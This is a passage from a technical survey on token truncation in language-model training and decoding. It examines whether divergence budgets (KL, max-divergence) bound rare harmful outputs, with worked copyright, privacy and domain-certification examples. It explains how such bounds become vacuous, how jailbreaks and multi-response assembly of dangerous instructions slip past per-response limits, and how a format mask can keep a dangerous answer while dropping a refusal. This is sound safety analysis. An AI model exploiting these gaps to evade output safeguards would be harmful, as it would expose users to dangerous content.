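*Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (Dia, 2026) compares training with and without truncation more directly. Its method, ANTS, keeps tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the largest logit. In the four-token example, the standard deviation is 0.86, so n = 1 keeps A and B, and n = 2 keeps C as well. The rule uses logits before temperature is applied, so temperature doesn't affect which tokens it keeps.

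ANTS sets n to the entropy of the distribution times a factor γ, so it keeps more tokens when the model is uncertain. For each response, a bandit algorithm (which learns from repeated trials which option does best) picks γ from ten values between 5 and 32, or switches truncation off. It scores each option by the entropy of the distribution after truncation. At any one position, removing the least probable tokens can't raise the entropy, so the score indicates how much variety an option preserves, not whether it leads to better answers.

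Dia trained a mixture-of-experts model with 33 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active, under three limits on response length. The baseline used temperature sampling without truncation. The table shows the difference between ANTS and this baseline, averaged over training checkpoints.

| Test | 8K tokens | 16K tokens | 32K tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025, mathematics | +3.7 points | +4.0 | +7.0 |
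| IFBench strict, following instructions | +1.9 points | +7.6 | +10.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 0.0 points | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| Codeforces, programming | −59 rating | +230 | +212 |
| Mean of the tests scored in percent | +1.9 points | +3.8 | +5.2 |

The mean gain rises with length, as we would expect if a longer response gives rare tokens more chances to derail it. The exception is Codeforces at 8K, where ANTS did worse than the baseline. Shorter programs don't explain this, because ANTS produced about 40% more solution tokens there than the baseline.

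These gains may not all come from learning, because ANTS also shapes the sampling when Dia tests the model. At 32K, ANTS led on IFBench from the first recorded checkpoint, which is consistent with an immediate benefit from decoding. Testing both trained models with the same decoder would separate the effect of training from that of decoding.

The paper also doesn't specify whether the trainer renormalizes over the tokens that ANTS kept. If the trainer doesn't, the gradients contain the ∇ ln Z bias. Dia reports that without the option to switch truncation off, training began well but the entropy, KL and gradient norm later grew too large. An uncorrected mask could cause this, but so could other things. The paper gives no figures for that version, so the claim that training needs this option rests on a developer's remark, while the gains in the table come from a comparison with a baseline.

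### An experiment that would separate the effects

None of these experiments changes the trainer's reference while holding the sampler fixed. *Stale but Stable* shows that a large model can train without truncation, and Beam shows that a large model can train with truncation and replay, but the two differ in almost every other way.

A decisive test would train the same base model on the same data in three ways:

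- The sampler doesn't truncate.
- The sampler uses a nucleus of 0.99, and the trainer scores the tokens with raw probabilities.
- The sampler uses the same nucleus, and the trainer replays the masks.

Comparing the last two runs would show the effect of the reference, and comparing the first and last would show the effect of truncating the data. An engine like VeXact would remove numerical differences, and a single update per batch would remove policy lag. VeXact is slower than an ordinary engine, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model is small enough that each run could be repeated with several seeds.

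The researchers would have to test all three models under the same decoders, with and without truncation, and record the probability mass kept and the raw KL divergence from the base model. Benchmark scores measured with nucleus sampling at 0.99 would not reflect any change outside the nucleus.

The matching test for distillation would compare two runs that both generate the student's text with nucleus sampling, with the loss masked in only one. If the student starts close to its teachers, as Reflection AI's did after initial supervised training, the benchmark scores may barely differ. The four-token example suggests that the raw KL from the teacher would differ more, because the masked loss does not directly train the student to recover tokens it has stopped sampling.

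## Whether a divergence budget can bound rare harmful outputs

How well a divergence budget keeps harmful outputs rare depends on which divergence it limits and how probable those outputs are under the reference.

### Two bounds on a rare event

Let E be a set of harmful outputs, P the deployed system and Q the reference. Under max-divergence, P(y) is at most e^(D∞(P‖Q)) times Q(y) for every output y. Adding this up over the outputs in E gives

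P(E) ≤ e^(D∞(P‖Q)) × Q(E).

KL divergence gives a weaker bound. Merge all outputs into two outcomes, "in E" and "not in E". Merging can't increase KL, so with p = P(E) and q = Q(E),

KL(P‖Q) ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The terms p ln p and (1 − p) ln(1 − p) add up to at least −ln 2, and −(1 − p) ln(1 − q) is never negative. Rearranging what remains gives

P(E) ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + ln 2) / ln(1/Q(E)).

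Suppose harmful outputs have a total probability of 10⁻⁹ under the reference, and the budget is 10 nats, roughly the earlier estimate for an entire response. The max-divergence bound on their probability is then 22,000 × 10⁻⁹, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the KL bound is 10.7/20.7, or 0.52. In a million responses, the max-divergence bound allows about 22 harmful ones, while the KL bound allows more than half a million.

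A real system could reach the KL figure. If it produced harmful outputs in 52% of its responses and otherwise copied the reference, its KL divergence would be 10 nats. To guarantee a probability of 10⁻⁵ through KL alone, the budget for the whole response would have to be about 0.00008 nats. (This comes from the two-outcome formula, because the ln 2 keeps the simpler bound above 3%.)

*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) finds that a budget gives no protection against E once it reaches the surprisal of E, −ln Q(E), because a system can then produce E every time and stay within the budget. In the example, the surprisal is 20.7 nats. This threshold is the same for KL, max-divergence and every Rényi divergence between them. Below the threshold, the max-divergence bound on the probability of E falls exponentially as the budget shrinks, but a KL budget of half the surprisal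 still allows E about half the time.

A KL limit becomes more useful if the log ratio rarely strays from its average. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, prove that if it stays within a fraction ε of the average except with probability δ, then

P(E) ≤ e^((1 + ε) × KL(P‖Q)) × Q(E) + δ.

With 10 nats and ε = 0.1, the first term is only 6 × 10⁻⁵. But δ is hard to bound tightly by sampling. A developer who finds no exceptions in 10,000 responses can conclude with 95% confidence only that δ is below about 0.0003.

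### How the reference changes the bound

Both bounds depend on Q(E), and truncating the reference can lower or raise it. If the decoder excludes every output in E, then Q(E) = 0, and any finite budget requires P(E) = 0. This is the strongest guarantee a reference can give, but it also rules out any harmless outputs that the decoder excludes. As we saw earlier, a nucleus that removes 1% of the probability at each step excludes nearly all of the raw model's 1,000-token responses. A system without truncation would therefore exceed any finite budget, mostly because of harmless text.

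Truncation makes the harmful outputs in E more likely if the decoder keeps them. Suppose E consists of 1,000-token responses with a total raw probability of 10⁻⁹, and all their tokens stay inside a nucleus that holds 99% of the probability at each step. Renormalizing at every step multiplies their total probability by 1/0.99^1000, or about 23,000, which raises it to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵.

With a raw reference, Q(E) stays at 10⁻⁹, but the deployed system's decoder adds to the divergence. The table assumes 1,000-token responses and up to 10 nats of max-divergence from training. In the last two rows, those 10 nats are the system's entire divergence from the truncated reference.

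| Reference | Deployed system's decoder | Max-divergence | Bound on P(E) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | no truncation | 10 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Raw | removes 1% per step | 20 | 0.51 |
| Raw | removes 5% per step | 61 | none |
| Truncated, E excluded | stays within the reference's kept sets | 10 | 0 |
| Truncated, E kept | stays within the reference's kept sets | 10 | 0.51 |

In the third row, decoding alone can add 51 nats, which is more than the surprisal of E. The bound would therefore be vacuous even for a model with no further training.

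### Zero probability as a judgement or a by-product

Whether a zero in the reference distribution should forbid an output depends on why the zero is there. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025), the zeros are deliberate. The ideal reference for a health chatbot, for example, would give zero probability to any text that isn't about health. Nobody has such a reference, so Emde and colleagues replace it with a guide, a small language model trained only on text from the permitted domain. The guide makes forbidden outputs extremely unlikely, but its softmax never gives them zero probability.

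The guide doesn't take the user's prompt as input, so no prompt can raise the probability it assigns to a forbidden output. The drawback is that this probability also can't depend on whether the answer suits the question. For example, "Once a year" is a good answer to how often someone should file a tax return but a bad answer to how often they should shower.

The zeros from nucleus sampling come instead from a threshold chosen to improve text quality, and which tokens it excludes depends only on how probable each token is after the text so far. It can exclude a harmless but unusual word, and it can keep every further token of a harmful answer once that answer has begun, because each of those tokens may be highly probable. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, can make the opening words probable too. The zeros from a grammar mask depend only on the required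 format. In the earlier JSON example, the mask excluded the refusal and kept the dangerous answer.

Tests provide almost the same evidence about a very unlikely output that the decoder keeps as about one that it excludes. A million test responses have only a 0.1% chance of including an event with probability 10⁻⁹. But a max-divergence budget of 10 nats allows that event's probability to rise to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ and allows no excluded event. Defenders of a truncated reference can again point out that no tester ever saw the excluded outputs, but such a large difference is justified only if someone has judged those outputs to be unacceptable.

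### Copyright and near access-freeness

Copyright researchers use max-divergence to limit how often a model reproduces protected works. Vyas and colleagues call a model k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, its divergence from a "safe" model trained without that work is at most k. With max-divergence, the event bound limits how much more likely the model is than the safe model to produce output substantially similar to the work. A model trained without a long passage is extremely unlikely to generate it by chance, so even a fairly large k can keep copying rare.

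Training a safe model for every work would be impractical. Vyas and colleagues therefore split the training data in two, so that each work appears in only one half, and train models q₁ and q₂ on the halves. For any given work, one of the two is safe. Their CP-Δ algorithm combines them into

p(y) = min(q₁(y), q₂(y))/Z,

where Z is the sum of the minima and equals 1 − TV(q₁, q₂). Since p(y) is never more than 1/Z times q₁(y) or q₂(y), its max-divergence from each is at most −ln Z.

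Truncating the two models separately can leave nothing to combine. Suppose q₁ has memorized a passage that continues with A, and q₂ was not trained on that passage.

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q₁, raw | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| q₂, raw | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Minimum, raw | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| q₁, nucleus of 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| q₂, nucleus of 0.95 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
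| Minimum, truncated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without truncation, Z is 0.05 and the divergence at this step is at most 3.0 nats. Truncation makes Z zero, so the combined model's distribution is undefined. Memorization makes a zero Z more likely, because a memorized token is often the only one in the nucleus.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) blends a risky model, trained on data that may include protected works, with a safe one trained only on openly licensed text. It explicitly assumes that the two models have the same support, as softmax normally ensures. At each step, the blend is as close to the risky model as possible while its KL divergence from the safe model stays within an allowance. Each token adds k nats to the allowance and unused nats carry over, so a response of up to T tokens has a total budget of k × T. If a developer then truncated the blend, the divergence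 would stay finite, but the budget would not cover the −ln Z that truncation can add at each step.

Across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in measured copying between the risky and safe models. Vijayavallabh tested what the budget itself guarantees, using 758 passages of 64 tokens from protected books. He and colleagues used k = 3 and 200 tokens, which gives a budget of 600 nats. The median passage has a surprisal of 205 nats under the safe model, and none reaches 600, so the budget alone doesn't rule out copying any of them.

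A budget of 100 nats (k = 0.5) gives only a weak bound. For a 50-token passage with the median surprisal of 160 nats, the KL formula caps the probability of copying at 0.63. At this setting, language-model judges found no improvement over the safe model alone.

In Vijayavallabh's experiments, the method prevented copying at many settings where the budget guaranteed nothing. The blend began to reproduce passages only when k reached 0.88 to 1.17 times their surprisal per token.

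#### Repeated prompts and loopholes

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), Aloni Cohen objects that near access-freeness limits only one response at a time. He constructs a model that stays within k of a source of random bits but leaks a little training data in every response. With enough prompts, a user can reconstruct the whole dataset with probability above 99%. The same problem affects harmful outputs. Suppose a user can assemble dangerous instructions from three responses, and the reference would produce all three parts with probability 10⁻⁹. Three budgets of 10 nats total 30 nats, which exceeds the 20.7 nats of surprisal for the three parts together, so the budgets don't prevent the system from producing all of them.

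Cohen's second construction works because CP-Δ doesn't fix k in advance. It stores each work under a description of its ideas. Given that description, one model returns the work verbatim, and the other gives it a tiny probability. The minimum of the two models' probabilities is then zero for everything except the work, so renormalizing gives the work a probability of 1. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the divergence equals the work's surprisal, and a bound that large allows any probability up to 1. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings.

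Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, also find that CP-Δ's bounds can be too large to be meaningful. They prevent infinities by giving every output a probability of at least e⁻²⁰. They then divide each token's probability by the geometric mean over the vocabulary and compare these relative probabilities. Without the floor, a single excluded token would make the mean zero. If all but 20 of 32,000 tokens keep their proportions to one another, the average-based distance between the two models is at most 0.025.

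They prove limits on data extraction under further assumptions, but a small relative divergence doesn't bound harmful events in general. Suppose a reference model with a 32,000-token vocabulary begins with a refusal token 99.9% of the time, and a new system makes that token 1,000 times less likely relative to every other token. The probability of not refusing rises from 0.1% to about 50%. Yet the largest log ratio between the two systems' relative probabilities is only ln(1,000)/32,000, or about 0.0002, because changing one token barely affects the mean log probability across the vocabulary.

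### Private text generation

Zero probabilities cause the same problem in differential privacy. A program that writes text based on confidential documents is differentially private if removing any one document would barely change its output distribution. In the strictest version, the max-divergence between the distributions with and without the document must be small in both directions.

*InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) explains why ordinary top-k sampling fails this test. If the program chooses the top-k set from logits that depend on the documents, removing one document can push a token out of the set. The token's probability then falls from a positive value to zero, which makes the privacy loss infinite. An infinite loss is appropriate because anyone who sees the token can tell that the document was present.

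The program could take the top-k set from the public logits, which the model computes without any documents. But this could exclude words that are rare in general and common in the documents. Their repair, Top-k+, adds a margin:

1. The model computes the public logits, then a set of private logits with each of the B documents.
2. The program limits each difference between private and public logits to the range from −C to C, averages the differences over the documents, and adds the average to the public logits. One document can then move a logit by at most C/B.
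3. The program finds the k-th largest public logit and keeps every token whose public logit is no more than 2C/B below it.
4. It samples from the kept tokens, using the combined logits.

The margin is 2C/B because one document can raise a token's logit by up to C/B and lower the top-k threshold by the same amount. The set therefore contains every token that a single document could bring into the top k, though it can miss a token that many documents raise together. Removing a document never changes the support, because the set depends only on public logits.

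With C = 1 and B = 7, the margin is 0.29, so the set includes tokens at least 75% as likely as the k-th most likely token under the public model. In experiments, the margin added about 10 tokens. On medical notes with k = 100 and seven documents per generated text, the MAUVE score was 72.0%, compared with 70.4% without truncation and 68.6% without private documents. An earlier method needed about eight times as much computation for similar quality.

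A finite divergence can still be large. With the same C and B and a temperature of 1, one document can change a token's log probability by up to 0.29, so the total change over 500 tokens could reach 143 nats. Vinod and colleagues instead limit each Rényi divergence to a constant times its order, which keeps the KL divergence below 5.1 nats in this example. They then convert this limit into a guarantee that allows a failure probability of δ = 10⁻⁶.

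A developer with a divergence budget could use the same approach, using only the base model's logits, with a margin, to choose which tokens to keep, and applying that set to both the base and the trained system. Training can then never move the system outside the reference's support.

### Making whole-output bounds tighter

Bounds over whole outputs may be too loose to use, as the 600-nat copyright budget suggests, but limiting output length can tighten them. If a developer wants to keep P(E) below 10⁻⁶ when Q(E) is 10⁻⁹ under the raw model, the total max-divergence can be at most 6.9 nats. Even if training adds nothing, a decoder that removes 1% of the probability mass per step reaches this limit after 687 tokens, and one that removes 5% reaches it after 135. The limit is therefore feasible for short answers but not for long reasoning.

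Another reply is to apply the budget once per response. In Vijayavallabh's version, the safe model writes n complete responses and any rule picks one. The probability of an output is then at most n times its probability under the safe model, so the max-divergence is at most ln n, however long the response is. With 64 responses, this limit is 4.2 nats, and an event with probability 10⁻⁹ under the safe model has a probability below 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ after selection. Truncating the safe model's distribution doesn't make the divergence infinite, because every candidate is sampled from that truncated distribution.

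But the system's output can be no better than the best response the safe model generates. Generating 64 responses took about 22 times as much compute as Anchored Decoding on a server that ran only the safe model, and at equal compute the judges preferred Anchored Decoding. The guarantee also depends on the safe model being safe. When Vijayavallabh deliberately trained safe models on protected passages, selection increased their copying up to sevenfold.

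#### Checking each output

A program can also enforce the budget on each output as it is generated. CP-k, another algorithm from Vyas and colleagues, draws outputs from a capable model until it finds one whose log ratio to every safe model is at most k. If a safe model gives an output zero probability, the log ratio is infinite and CP-k rejects the output, so the system's divergence stays finite.

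The earlier system with probabilities 0.60, 0.38, 0.02 and 0 is infinitely far from the top-2 reference. With a suitable k, the check rejects C and accepts the other 98% of draws, which lowers the max-divergence to 0.03 nats. But longer outputs are less likely to pass. If each token has a 2% chance of falling outside the reference, 13% of 100-token outputs pass and only about two in a billion 1,000-token outputs do. CP-k might then draw for a very long time, and Cohen notes that it can fail to finish.

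Emde and colleagues' method, VALID, declines to answer after R failed draws. It accepts an output of N tokens only if its probability under the main model is at most 2^(kN) times its probability under the guide, so

P(y) ≤ R × 2^(kN) × guide(y).

This bound holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks. In a medical test with one draw, limiting the probability of each out-of-domain test response to 10⁻⁵ required rejecting 15% of legitimate responses. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, and a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ reduced it to 47.7%. These limits apply to individual responses. The probability of producing any forbidden response at all is a sum over far more texts than anyone could list, so it could be much higher.

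As in training, the program has to use the probability with which the decoder drew the output. If it used the model's raw probabilities while nucleus sampling removed 1% of the probability at each step, the true bound for a 1,000-token output would be 23,000 times higher than the calculated one.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) uses several models as references and assumes that at least s of them are safe. Its algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and decides at random whether to accept it. The acceptance probability is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give the output, divided by the average over all the models. After R rejections, the algorithm abstains. If s of the models each produce harmful outputs with probability at most 10⁻⁹, the combined system does so with probability at most R × 10⁻⁹, or 10⁻⁸ for ten rounds.

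Truncation is meant to improve output quality, but when s = 1, truncating a single model can block a harmless output that the other models could generate. If three models assign probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0 to such an output, the algorithm always rejects it when s = 1 and accepts it 75% of the time when s = 2.

#### Allowing a small failure probability

Smooth max-divergence avoids rejecting a whole system over a few excluded outputs. Its event bound is

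P(E) ≤ e^(D∞^δ(P‖Q)) × Q(E) + δ.

When the reference assigns E zero probability, this leaves P(E) ≤ δ. Harmful outputs can account for all of δ, so δ must be no larger than the probability of harm the developer will accept. With δ = 0.001, a system could give dangerous instructions in one of every thousand responses and still meet the budget.
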